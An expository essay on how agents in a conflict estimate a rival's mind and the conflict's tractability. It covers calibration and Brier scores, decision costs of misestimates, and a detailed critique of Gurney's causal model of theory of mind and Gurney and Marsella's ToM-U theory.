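# Uncertainty about other minds: when an agent's estimate of a rival or a conflict differs from the truth

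## Three estimates an agent makes about a conflict

An agent in a conflict can rarely observe its opponent's mind. A general does not see the enemy's orders, and a negotiator does not know the lowest price the other side would accept. Both act on estimates that can be wrong. Psychologists study how people form these estimates. Game theorists and political scientists work out what happens when two sides hold estimates that cannot both be right, and computer scientists now build programs that must form estimates too. Researchers in all these fields study how far estimates are from the truth and what harm the errors do.

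Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe beliefs, aims and other mental states to someone and use them to predict what that person will do. Using this ability is called mentalising. Premack and Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978, in work on chimpanzees. Its best-known test is the Sally-Anne task, which is designed for children. A child watches a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

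Sally will look in the basket because she doesn't know the marble was moved. To give that answer, a child has to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is, which children can do by about age four (Leslie, 1994). Younger children's trouble seems to come partly from their own knowledge of where the marble is. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites an experiment in which three-year-olds did significantly better once the design removed this "curse of knowledge". Adults are also prone to it when they try to take the perspective of someone who knows less.

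The focal agent is the agent whose beliefs and choices are being examined, and the rival is the other agent in the conflict, whose mind the focal agent tries to read. In the Sally-Anne task, the child is the focal agent and Sally takes the rival's place, although the task involves no conflict. Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that an agent takes. In *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*, Gross words the first step for this task as "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" and the second as "I think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks" the marble is there. An army that attacks from the south because the enemy expects it in the north has taken one such step. If it worries that the enemy has foreseen the switch, it is reasoning more deeply. This regress has to stop somewhere, and in Gurney and Marsella's *The Theory of Mind Utility*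 (2026), a formal account of mentalising, the focal agent's own ability limits how many steps it can take, while its estimate of the rival's ability limits how many it attributes to the rival.

### Missing knowledge and chance

The focal agent could find out some of what it does not know. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on risk in engineering, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (others write aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. Uncertainty about the size of the rival's reserve is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether a stray shell will hit the ammunition store on the day of the battle is, for practical purposes, aleatory. The classification depends on the observer and the time. If the rival picks its route by tossing a coin, the route is a matter of chance before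 the toss, but afterwards it is a fact that a spy could report.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that machine learning researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean several different mathematical quantities each, and have repeatedly confused a model's predictions with the process that generates the data. "The chance of winning" invites the same confusion, because it can mean either the focal agent's belief or the true chance that the belief is about. A true chance of 0.7 means that, with every knowable fact about the two sides taken into account, the focal agent would win seven times in ten if sides like these met many times under the same conditions. If the focal agent believes its chance is 0.9, the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 comes from missing or mistaken knowledge. Better intelligence could close that gap, but it could not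 make the outcome certain.

### Capacity, tractability and plausibility

Gurney's causal model distinguishes the true state of a conflict from the perceived one in three respects: the rival's capacity, how tractable the conflict is, and how plausible the focal agent's own account of the rival's mind is.

Capacity is what the rival is able to do, by reasoning or by strength. Its true capacity is a fact about the rival, such as how many moves ahead it can plan or how many troops it can field. The focal agent must estimate this from signs alone, and the rival may have reasons to fake them.

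Tractability is whether analysis can find a solution to the conflict. This is a fact about the conflict and does not depend on either side's opinion. Gurney's example of a solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the analysis takes a minute because each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. An agent that misjudges tractability may look for a solution that does not exist, or labour to read the rival's mind when it could have calculated what to do.

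Whether a conflict is tractable is a separate question from whether a settlement acceptable to both sides exists. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The game has a well-known solution (show heads half the time, at random), yet the players have nothing to settle, because whatever one gains the other loses. Two states in dispute over a province may have many ways of dividing it that both would prefer to war, even if analysis cannot determine which one they will reach.

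Suppose the focal agent concludes that the rival is holding back because it believes reinforcements are on their way to the focal agent's side. This account of the rival's mind is an estimate, and the focal agent must then judge whether it is plausible enough to rely on. That judgment is an estimate about an estimate, and the agent may accept a false account or reject a true one. The account's truth depends only on the rival's state of mind, so it can be true even if there are no reinforcements. In the same way, "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" can be true when the marble is in the box.

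The rival's behaviour is usually the only evidence for the check, and it often fits more than one explanation. A rival that withdraws from a border town may be frightened or laying an ambush. Gurney and Marsella state that, in their framework, high confidence means that the behaviour is intelligible, and the chosen explanation may still be wrong.

### Accuracy and calibration

An agent that states its estimates as probabilities can be inaccurate or poorly calibrated, and a measure of one error may not detect the other. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to what turns out to be true. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches the share of cases in which the statement is true. For example, it rains on 20% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain.

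An agent's confidence can be calibrated even when it knows almost nothing about the case in front of it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibrated forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days. A second forecaster, added here for comparison, announces 50% every day. It rains on half the days, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but someone who follows the same rule never carries an umbrella and is right only half the time.

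The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out true, written as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Take a focal agent that predicts whether two rivals will back down:

- It states 0.8, and the rival backs down: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- It states 0.6, and the rival fights: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

The Brier score is the mean of the two, 0.20. An agent that answered 0.5 to everything would score 0.25. In the umbrella example, the forecaster who distinguishes wet days from dry ones scores 0.16 on average, and the one who always announces 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score therefore reflects a difference between them that calibration does not.

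Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure for the United States Weather Bureau. He summed the squared differences over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2, twice the range commonly used today. In his example of ten actual forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to state 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42. Brier concluded, as in the umbrella example, that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1.

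He also wanted a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misstating their beliefs. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, an agent that states 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better, while one that states certainty can expect 0.30. The first agent's estimate is exactly right, and its expected score is above zero only because the outcome is uncertain. A middling Brier score therefore does not prove that an estimate was poor.

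Calibration is harder to check than to define because it is a property of many cases together. Bairaktari and colleagues show that when every forecast in a sample is a slightly different number, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have room for improvement, however large the sample. This happens because each number has only one outcome attached to it, so someone looking back can always replace the number with that outcome. Grouping forecasts with similar values solves the problem but requires many forecasts, which a weather bureau has and a government that has fought three wars does not.

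### When an error costs something

Suppose a settlement gives the focal agent 50, while fighting gives it, on average, 100 times its chance of winning, minus 10 for losses from the fight itself. Fighting is then better only if the chance of winning is above 0.6. The agent chooses using its estimate of that chance, but what it receives on average depends on the true chance.

| Believed chance | True chance | What it does | What it should do | Expected loss |
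|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | fight | fight | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | fight | settle | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | fight | settle | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | settle | fight | 5 |

An agent that estimates its chance of winning at 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 loses nothing by the error, because it would have fought anyway. An agent that estimates 0.65 when the truth is 0.55 makes an error half as large, but it fights for an expected 45 and gives up a settlement worth 50. It would lose no more if it were nearly certain of winning. The estimate affects the outcome only by determining whether the agent fights, which it does above 0.6, or settles. If the estimate is on the wrong side of 0.6, the expected loss is 100 times the distance between the true chance and 0.6.

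An error, then, does no harm unless it changes an action. Similarly, according to Stanford University's tutorial *Value-of-Information*, information is worthless to someone whose decision it will not change. Suppose the focal agent thinks its true chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Settling and fighting without knowing which is true both have an expected payoff of 50. A scout who could find out would let the agent settle for 50 if the chance is 0.5 and fight for 60 if it is 0.7, an average of 55, so the scout is worth 5. If the two possibilities were 0.7 and 0.8, the agent would fight in either case, so the scout would be worth nothing even though it would still remove the agent's uncertainty.

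The rule doesn't excuse sloppy estimates, because an error that is harmless in one decision may be harmful in another. If the settlement paid 70 instead of 50, the threshold would rise to 0.8, and an agent that believed 0.9 when the truth was 0.7 would reject the settlement and lose 10 by doing so. This is why calibration matters. Bairaktari and colleagues give an equivalent definition of it, under which forecasts are calibrated if no decision maker who relies on them alone would gain by systematically swapping one action for another, whatever the stakes.

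An error can also matter by changing the rival's action instead of the focal agent's. Suppose the rival notices the focal agent's false confidence, becomes alarmed and calls in an ally, which lowers the focal agent's true chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. The focal agent still fights, as it would have with a correct estimate, but its error has reduced the expected payoff from 60 to 40. One reason methods for forecasting rain apply only partly to rivals is that weather does not respond to forecasts.

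### Truth, estimate and action

These sums are easy because all the numbers are given. In a real conflict, an investigator has to find the numbers, and is tempted to infer the missing ones from those already known.

An agent's action is a poor guide to its estimate. In the example above, a decision to fight is compatible with any belief from just over 0.6 to certainty. Even that range may be wrong, since people do not always act on their beliefs. Gurney describes a player who knows the equilibrium of a game but defects anyway, out of emotion or habit. An observer who saw only the move would mistake this belief-action gap for a misreading of the game. Sometimes the behaviour may not involve an estimate of another mind at all. Gurney recounts an experiment in which people responded faster when their own perspective matched that of a figure on a screen. Psychologists had long taken this as a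 sign that people adopt another's perspective automatically, but the effect remained when experimenters replaced the figure with an arrow.

Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an action can be the best possible one under an agent's beliefs even when those beliefs match nothing in the world, so a sensible action doesn't show that the belief behind it is true. A win doesn't show this either. The agent that fights with a true chance of 0.55 should have taken the settlement, but it still wins more often than not, and each time it wins it collects 90, far more than the settlement offered.

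Any study of wrong estimates should therefore be judged by whether researchers can observe the truth, the estimate and the action, or only some of them. In the Sally-Anne task, they can observe the first two. The experimenter fixes what Sally has and has not seen, and the child's answer gives the estimate, but the child has nothing to win or lose by the answer and does not act on it. The task can show that a four-year-old understands Sally's mistake, but not whether the child would use that understanding in a fight over the marble.

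## A causal model that separates the true state from the perceived one

Mentalising takes effort and does not always help. Most computer scientists who write mentalising programs study how an agent should infer what another is thinking. Gurney published his causal model in June 2026 to work out when an agent in a conflict should try. He was prompted partly by ASIST, a programme of DARPA, the United States military's research agency. Researchers in the programme built AI coaches with something like theory of mind to help search-and-rescue teams. The coaches made useful contributions, but their ability to mentalise was largely redundant because the teams could excel at the tasks with little social interaction.

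The model is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Equations describe how each variable depends on its causes. Gurney specifies the direction of most effects but not their weights, so any worked example has to supply its own. Most of his equations have a random error term, omitted here for simplicity.

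| Symbol | Variable | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Complexity | 0 to 1 | Number of agents, stakes and history of the conflict |
| IA | Information asymmetry | 0 to 1 | How far the agents hold different information |
| OT | Objective tractability | 0 or 1 | Whether the conflict has an analytical solution |
| S | Sophistication | 0 to 1 | The focal agent's reasoning capacity |
| OS | Observable signals | 0 to 1 | Cues to the rival's capacity and intentions |
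| POT | Perceived tractability | 0 to 1 | The focal agent's belief that a solution exists |
| AT | Accessible tractability | 0 to 1 | Whether the focal agent can derive the solution |
| PS | Perceived opponent sophistication | 0 to 1 | The focal agent's estimate of the rival's reasoning capacity |
| RS | Relative sophistication | above 0 | S divided by PS |
| ToM | Engagement state | 0, 1 or 2 | Not engaged; engaged and rejected; engaged and accepted |
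| EA | Epistemic accuracy | 0 to 1 | How accurate the focal agent's account of the rival is |

The first four variables are the inputs. Sophistication combines depth of reasoning, skill at modelling opponents and skill at recognising which game, if any, the agents are playing. Gurney points out that an agent that reasons deeply but is poor at recognising the game may find the best solution to the wrong problem. His model cannot represent such an agent, however, because it uses a single number for all three abilities.

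The model has separate variables for the conflict's true tractability and the focal agent's belief about it, but for the rival's sophistication it includes only the focal agent's belief. Gurney suggests linking two copies of the model, one for each agent, so that each agent's behaviour supplies the other's signals. The rival's true sophistication would then be S in the second copy. But in his first equation the signals depend only on complexity and information asymmetry, so rivals of different sophistication would give off the same signals in the same conflict, apart from random error.

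### The estimate of the rival

The focal agent starts from its own sophistication and corrects the estimate as signals come in. Equation 3 is a weighted average of the two:

PS = δ·S + (1 − δ)·g(OS)

The function g turns signals into an estimate of sophistication, and δ is the weight on self-projection. At δ = 1 the agent assumes that the rival is exactly like itself, while at δ = 0 it goes by the signals alone. Experiments support self-projection as the starting point but do not show how strongly a given signal should move the estimate, so Gurney leaves g open. Equation 4 then compares the focal agent with its estimate of the rival:

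RS = S / PS

Suppose the focal agent's sophistication is 0.8, the rival's is 0.3, and the signals are perfectly informative, so that g(OS) is also 0.3.

| Focal agent | PS | RS | Distance of RS from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-projection weight 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Self-projection weight 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct estimate | 0.30 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

The agent with the weight of 0.9 overestimates the rival by 0.45, and the agent with the weight of 0.2 overestimates it by only 0.10. In the model, the distance of RS from 1 is one prompt for an agent to mentalise, so the agent with the larger error gets the weaker prompt. An agent that relied entirely on self-projection would have an RS of 1 against every rival, so it would get no prompt from this source.

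RS = 1 means that the agent thinks it and its rival are equal, which in this example is badly wrong. Gurney, however, describes RS as a measure of miscalibration and takes RS = 1 to mean accurate calibration. On that reading, an agent that knew the truth, and so had an RS of 2.67, would be overestimating its advantage. Measuring the error would require comparing PS with the rival's true sophistication, which the model has no variable for.

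The pattern may still describe people correctly. Someone who takes a rival to be much like himself may see nothing about the rival that needs explaining. But Gurney also offers the model as a decision procedure for AI systems, and for that use it is a defect if the most mistaken agent has the least reason to reconsider.

The ratio also treats superiority and inferiority differently. An agent at 0.8 that puts its rival at 0.4 has an RS of 2, which is 1 away from equality. If the numbers are swapped, RS is 0.5, which is only 0.5 away. An agent that believes it is outmatched can never be more than 1 away, whereas one that believes it is superior has no such limit. Yet the outmatched agent arguably has more need to understand its rival. Gurney chose a ratio instead of a difference because a ratio is easier to interpret across different levels of sophistication. The logarithm of the ratio would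 treat the two directions alike.

Other formalisms include the missing variable. A paper listed by the AI safety research programme MATS extends influence diagrams, another kind of causal graph, to agents that reason about each other's beliefs. It connects these diagrams to games of incomplete information without a common prior. In such games, each player has a "type", which represents what it privately knows and can include its own capacity. Players can start with different beliefs about each other's types. These games therefore separate the truth about the rival from the focal agent's belief about it.

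### The estimate of the conflict

Equation 2 gives the focal agent's belief that the conflict has a solution:

POT = σ(OT + α·OS − β·C + γ·S)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1, and large negative numbers come close to 0. Gurney calls objective tractability the anchor of this belief. Signals raise the belief and complexity lowers it. He writes that sophistication "improves calibration".

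The equation as printed does not support this. Suppose a conflict has no solution, so that OT is 0, and let the signals be 0.8, complexity 0.3 and sophistication 0.7, with every weight set to 1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the agent is 77% sure of a solution that does not exist. If a solution did exist, its belief would be 0.90. Raising the agent's sophistication to 1 increases the false belief to 0.82, while raising complexity to 1 instead lowers it to 0.62. Sophistication raises the belief whether or not a solution exists, so it makes the estimate more accurate only when the conflict is solvable.

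Changing the weights would not help much. Objective tractability has no weight of its own, so a real solution adds exactly 1 to the input of the logistic function. All else equal, that raises the belief by less than 0.25 whatever the weights, so the true state has only a weak effect on the perceived one. One repair would be to give the sum of the other terms a plus sign when a solution exists and a minus sign when none does. In the example, the belief would then be 0.77 for the solvable conflict and 0.23 for the unsolvable one. Gurney explicitly leaves the functional forms open, so this objection applies to the equation and not to the idea behind it.

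An agent may believe that a solution exists and still be unable to work it out. Equation 5 represents this ability:

AT = σ(β₁·POT − β₂·C + β₃·S)

With weights of 1 again, accessible tractability is 0.79 in the solvable conflict and 0.76 in the unsolvable one. The agent appears almost as able to derive a solution when none exists, because the truth about the conflict enters equation 5 only through the agent's belief about it.

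### Whether a solution exists and whether anyone can find it

Gurney gives a Nash equilibrium as an example of an analytical solution. If having one is enough to make a conflict tractable, then almost every conflict that game theorists write down is tractable, because Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. A finite game has a finite number of players, each with a finite number of pure strategies, and the players may also choose among their strategies at random.

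Nash's proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. For any combination of strategies, the rule shifts each player's mixture towards the moves that would do better than that mixture, by more where the gain is larger. The rule is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one combination unchanged. No player has a better move at that combination, so it is an equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only such combination is both players showing heads half the time. Applying the rule repeatedly need not lead to an equilibrium.

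On this reading, objective tractability would equal 1 in nearly every case, so it would not help distinguish one conflict from another. Agents could also almost never believe in a solution that does not exist, which is one of the two errors Gurney wants the variable to capture.

Nash used the word "solvable" more narrowly. In one of his examples, two players each choose between two strategies. Both gain 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either strategy is an equilibrium, but Nash classes the game as unsolvable because the players do not reach an equilibrium if each follows a different one. Both can do the mathematics correctly and still lose 10 each. Each player needs to know what the other expects, so mentalising could help here even though equilibria exist and are easy to find.

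In another of Nash's unsolvable games, the players again want to match, but they prefer different matches. Nash remarks that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of the two. He does not give a reason, but it may be caution, since the strategies that produce that match risk a loss of 1 for each player and the alternatives risk a loss of 4. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are always solvable in his sense.

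Finding even one equilibrium can be hard. Computer scientists usually call a problem efficiently solvable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. They often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but that label applies to yes-or-no questions. The difficulty here is in finding an equilibrium, since the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out.

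*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes the principle behind PPAD, a class Papadimitriou defined for searches like this one. Each candidate solution in a finite set has at most one move forward to another candidate and one move back, so the moves form separate paths and loops. One path begins at an artificial starting point, and every other end of a path is an answer. Following the path from that starting point must therefore lead to an answer, but the path may be far too long to follow.

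Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that a problem is complete for PPAD if it is among the hardest in the class. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding a very close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) then showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that the problem is PPAD-complete even with two players. Unless every problem in PPAD is easy, which most specialists doubt, no efficient method can find an equilibrium in every two-player game. Under a similar assumption, Chen and colleagues showed that the problem remains hard after small random changes to the payoffs, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a few contrived games.

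Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when it only has to be approximate, meaning that no player could gain more than some small amount by switching strategies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts a proof by Rubinstein that, under suitable assumptions, finding an approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time if the permitted gain is a small enough constant. It is even harder to find the equilibrium with the highest payoff for a given player, which is NP-hard according to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*.

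All these results concern how the work grows as games get larger. Two-by-two games like Nash's can be solved by hand in minutes. His most realistic example, a three-player poker game with one-card hands, reduced to a few simultaneous equations, and he warned that much more complicated games might be feasible to analyze only with approximate computation. A general with three options can probably compute the equilibria once he has written his situation down as a game. He is more likely to err by writing down the wrong game or by picking an equilibrium that the enemy does not expect.

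Gurney could therefore define tractability by whether an agent with given resources can find a solution, or by whether the equilibria are solvable in Nash's sense. Accessible tractability is close to the first definition, but the only feature of the conflict that directly affects it is complexity, which represents the number of agents, the stakes and the history. High stakes do not make an equilibrium harder to compute, and a two-player game with a million strategies for each player might count as simple.

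### Deciding to mentalise and accepting the result

The focal agent begins to mentalise if a weighted sum passes a threshold. In equation 6, E is 1 if the following holds and 0 otherwise:

λ₁·IA + λ₂·(1 − AT) + λ₃·|RS − 1| > θE

The agent is more likely to mentalise if the two sides know different things, if it cannot derive a solution, or if it believes that it and the rival are unequal. Suppose information asymmetry is 0.5, accessible tractability is 0.8, and the weights and the threshold are all 1. In the earlier example, the agent with a self-projection weight of 0.9 has a sum of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.77, which is below the threshold, so it does not mentalise. The agent with a self-projection weight of 0.2 has a sum of 1.70, so it does. The first agent has the worse estimate but never tries to improve it by thinking about the rival's mind.

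Errors about tractability work through the second term. An agent that overlooks a real solution (a false negative) may mentalise needlessly, which wastes time and computing power and may also do harm. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) reports evidence that excessive theory of mind leads to something like paranoia, in which an agent reads too much into another's behaviour. An agent that believes in a solution that does not exist (a false positive) relies on analysis that cannot succeed and may ignore the rival's mind in a conflict where it matters.

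Gurney writes that a false positive suppresses mentalising entirely. Equation 6 does not imply this, because the other two terms can pass the threshold on their own. With the numbers used for equation 5, the second term is 0.24 in the unsolvable conflict and 0.21 in the solvable one. The conflict's true tractability would then hardly affect whether the agent mentalises.

Gurney's equation similarly doesn't match his description of information asymmetry. He calls it a necessary precondition, since an agent that already knows everything the rival knows has nothing to find out, but in the equation it is one term in a sum. With no asymmetry, an agent with an accessible tractability of 0.8 and an RS of 2 would still reach 1.2 and engage. Gurney acknowledges this. Multiplying by information asymmetry would make it a true precondition, but he keeps the sum for now because it is more flexible and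 because behaviour that looks like mentalising occurs under many conditions.

Once the agent has formed an account of the rival's mind, it decides whether to accept it. This is the model's version of the plausibility check. In equation 7, A is 1 if the agent has engaged and

λ₄·OS + λ₅·S − λ₆·C > θA

Otherwise A is 0. Equation 8, ToM = E + A, gives 0 for an agent that did not engage, 1 for one that engaged and rejected its account, and 2 for one that engaged and accepted it. Gurney intends the check to let other kinds of reasoning overrule a bad account.

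Equation 7 does not measure how well an account fits the rival's behaviour. Suppose two equally sophisticated agents watch the rival withdraw from the border town, and one infers fear while the other infers an ambush. If signals are 0.8, sophistication 0.7 and complexity 0.3, with weights and threshold of 1, the sum is 1.2 and both agents accept their accounts. They would still accept them if the rival's next move contradicted one account, as long as the signals stayed equally strong. Sophistication also raises the sum, so a more capable agent more readily accepts both good and bad accounts. Gurney and Marsella partly answer this objection in their companion theory, where acceptance depends on confidence built up from how well candidate accounts fit the behaviour.

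The diagram also doesn't match the equations. Gurney lists an arrow from perceived tractability straight to the engagement state, but equation 6 includes that belief only through accessible tractability. Equation 7 includes signals, sophistication and complexity, but they have no matching arrows. Anyone who simulates the model will have to choose between the two versions.

### Accuracy as the outcome

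The outcome of the model is the accuracy of the focal agent's account of the rival. Equation 9 makes it a weighted mixture of analysis, mentalising and intuition:

EA = w₁·f₁(AT) + w₂·f₂(RS) + w₃·f₃

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the engagement state. The weight on mentalising, w₂, is 0 if the agent did not engage or if it rejected its account, and is positive only if it accepted the account. A rejected account still affects the intuitive part, f₃, because an agent that has considered an idea and dropped it is in a different position from one that never had the idea.

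Gurney prefers accuracy to behaviour because of the belief-action gap. His examples are the player who knows the equilibrium and defects anyway, and a human operator who correctly understands what a machine can do but still overrides it. He therefore places behaviour outside the graph, as something that accuracy and relative sophistication jointly produce. He also argues that accuracy carries over to other settings, because whether one agent has understood another is the same question in a fight as in a joint project, even though the payoffs differ. This has a practical advantage for engineers, who can train a system to model others well and decide separately how it should act on what it has learned.

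An agent trained only for accuracy may put effort into modeling details of the rival's mind that don't affect its decision.

A more serious problem is that equation 9 does not compare the agent's estimates with the truth. The model omits the rival's actual beliefs and sophistication, and its mentalising part depends only on RS. For a focal agent at 0.8, the correct RS is 2.67 against a rival at 0.3 and 1 against a rival at 0.8, so no function of RS alone can score the correct value higher in both cases. In the analytical part, a false belief in a solution raises perceived tractability, which raises accessible tractability. If f₁ increases with accessible tractability, as seems natural, the model then assigns the agent greater accuracy because of its mistake.

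Gurney sets out to represent three gaps between truth and perception, but his equations include both the true and the perceived value only for tractability. For the rival's capacity, they include only the estimate. For the plausibility check, they include the decision to accept an account but no variable for whether the account is true.

Gurney acknowledges many of the model's gaps. It covers two agents in a single encounter and keeps sophistication fixed, although he thinks that in people and many AI systems it almost certainly changes over repeated encounters. He leaves for future work an arrow from accuracy back to signals, which would let one encounter affect the next. Intuition is represented by a random placeholder. He has not yet simulated the model, but plans to do so next to test whether an agent that mentalises selectively can be about as accurate as agents that use other methods,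 with fewer cycles of reasoning. To score that accuracy, he will have to give the simulated rival a known sophistication and known beliefs. Neither a revised version nor a published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

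## How an account of another mind gains confidence without being true

Gurney's causal model covers the decision to accept an account of the rival's mind, but not how the agent forms it. Gurney and Marsella describe that step in the Theory of Mind Utility, or ToM-U. Their agent reconstructs what the rival has seen and heard, in what order and from whom, and infers what the rival believes. It generates candidate accounts, scores each against the rival's behaviour, and adopts the best one if its confidence is high enough.

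Gurney and Marsella's main example is a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside the bag. If she has only the label to go by, she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts has already told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, she believes it contains popcorn. An observer who doesn't know about the friend can reason flawlessly and still wrongly conclude that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. Gurney and Marsella therefore expect mistakes about a person's sources to produce errors in a predictable direction.

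A false belief is different from an absent one. If Sam has never come across a bag, she believes nothing about its contents. A general who overlooks this difference may assume the enemy has a plan to counter reserve troops it has never heard of.

### How the agent searches

The agent scores how well each candidate account explains the rival's behaviour, from 0 to 1, then updates its confidence, C. If C rises above an upper threshold, the agent stops and adopts the candidate with the best score. Otherwise it continues until it has tried as many candidates as its sophistication allows, which is a whole number in ToM-U. It then adopts the best candidate if C is at least equal to a lower threshold, and rejects it if not. Gurney and Marsella's demonstration program sets the thresholds at 0.90 and 0.50 and lets the agent try three candidates.

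Sophistication also limits how many steps of reasoning an agent considers when it models a rival. The limit is the smaller of the agent's own sophistication and its estimate of the rival's. An agent with a sophistication of 4 that estimates its rival's at 2 considers only accounts in which the rival takes up to two steps. If the rival actually takes three, better scoring cannot help the agent find the true account, because it is not among the candidates.

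### What the confidence measures

The demonstration program computes confidence from the fit scores f₁ to fₙ:

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

Suppose the focal agent watches the rival withdraw from the border town and considers three accounts. The rival may be frightened (fit 0.5), laying an ambush (0.5), or acting on a belief that its supplies are running out (0.6). Confidence is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.90, and the agent adopts the account about supplies.

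We can treat each fit as a likelihood, meaning the probability that the rival would withdraw if the account were true. If the three accounts were equally probable beforehand and one of them must be true, the probability of the account about supplies is 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.375. The agent has a confidence of 0.90 but has adopted an account that is probably false.

The formula would give the probability that at least one of several events happens if the events were independent. Competing accounts of the same behaviour are not independent, because evidence for one is usually evidence against the others. An agent that has explained the behaviour as fear and then realises it could be an ambush should become less sure of fear, but C goes up.

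C describes the search as a whole, not the chosen account, so Gurney and Marsella take a high C to show only that the behaviour is intelligible. They also present the formula as only one admissible form. In any admissible form, confidence must start at 0, never fall, never exceed 1, and be at least as high as the best fit so far. Setting C equal to the best fit would meet these conditions and give 0.60 in the example. But no admissible form lets confidence fall when a second good explanation turns up. Treating a high C as a sign only of intelligibility also leaves a problem, because the agent still uses C to decide whether to adopt one particular account.

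The product formula lets an agent become confident by trying many poor accounts. Five accounts with a fit of 0.3 each give a C of 0.83, while two give 0.51. If the lower threshold were 0.6, an agent that can consider five accounts would accept one of them and an agent that can consider only two would reject both, though neither has found a good explanation. If C were equal to the best fit, both agents would have a C of 0.3 and reject every account.

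In Gurney and Marsella's own demonstration, the program accepted a false account of what Sam believed. They ran the version of the story with the trusted friend and removed parts of the program in turn. Without any representation of trust or of the friend's advice to ignore the label, the program inferred that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate, with a confidence of 0.752. With trust restored but not the advice, it correctly inferred that she believed it contained popcorn, with a confidence of 0.761. Those two numbers are too close to distinguish the true account from the false one. The full program reached 0.942. Gurney and Marsella chose the settings for illustration and collected no data from people, so the runs show how the theory can behave but not how often people make such mistakes.

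### What a rejected account leaves behind

When the agent rejects an account, it lowers the credibility of the relationships the account relied on. This loss of credibility fades with time but never disappears, and new evidence can only partly reverse it.

In the demonstration, an observer is committed to the idea that Sam believes the bag contains pickles. It tries three versions of this idea and rejects them all because none fits. The idea's credibility falls from 1 to about 0.6, below the 0.70 the program requires for the observer to stay committed, so in the next session the observer considers other accounts and finds the right one. If no further evidence arrives, the credibility of the original idea climbs back towards 0.83, so the observer could later return to it.

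Rejecting an account causes a lasting loss of credibility, but accepting a false one carries no such penalty, and nothing in this part of the theory prompts the agent to reconsider. Gurney and Marsella note that an agent with a poor view of the other person may reject a correct account, and that loss of credibility then counts against the true account. An account's truth affects the agent's decision only through how well the account fits, and a rival that wants to deceive will behave in ways that fit the false account.

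### How sure to be before acting

An agent may never be certain of its rival's mind, so it needs to know how much doubt it can act under. For example, suppose an agent playing matching pennies wins 1 when the coins match and loses 1 when they differ, and its account of the rival implies that the rival shows heads 70% of the time. If that is right, always showing heads wins an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round. If the rival actually shows heads 40% of the time, always showing heads loses an average of 0.2 a round. Equilibrium play averages 0 whatever the rival does.

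If the forecast is right with probability q, acting on it earns 0.4q − 0.2(1 − q) on average. This is above zero whenever q is above 1/3, so the agent can profit from a forecast that is probably wrong.

If the rival planted the false forecast to exploit it, the rival shows tails every time and wins every round. Acting on the forecast then has an expected payoff of 0.4q − (1 − q), which is positive only if q is above about 0.71.

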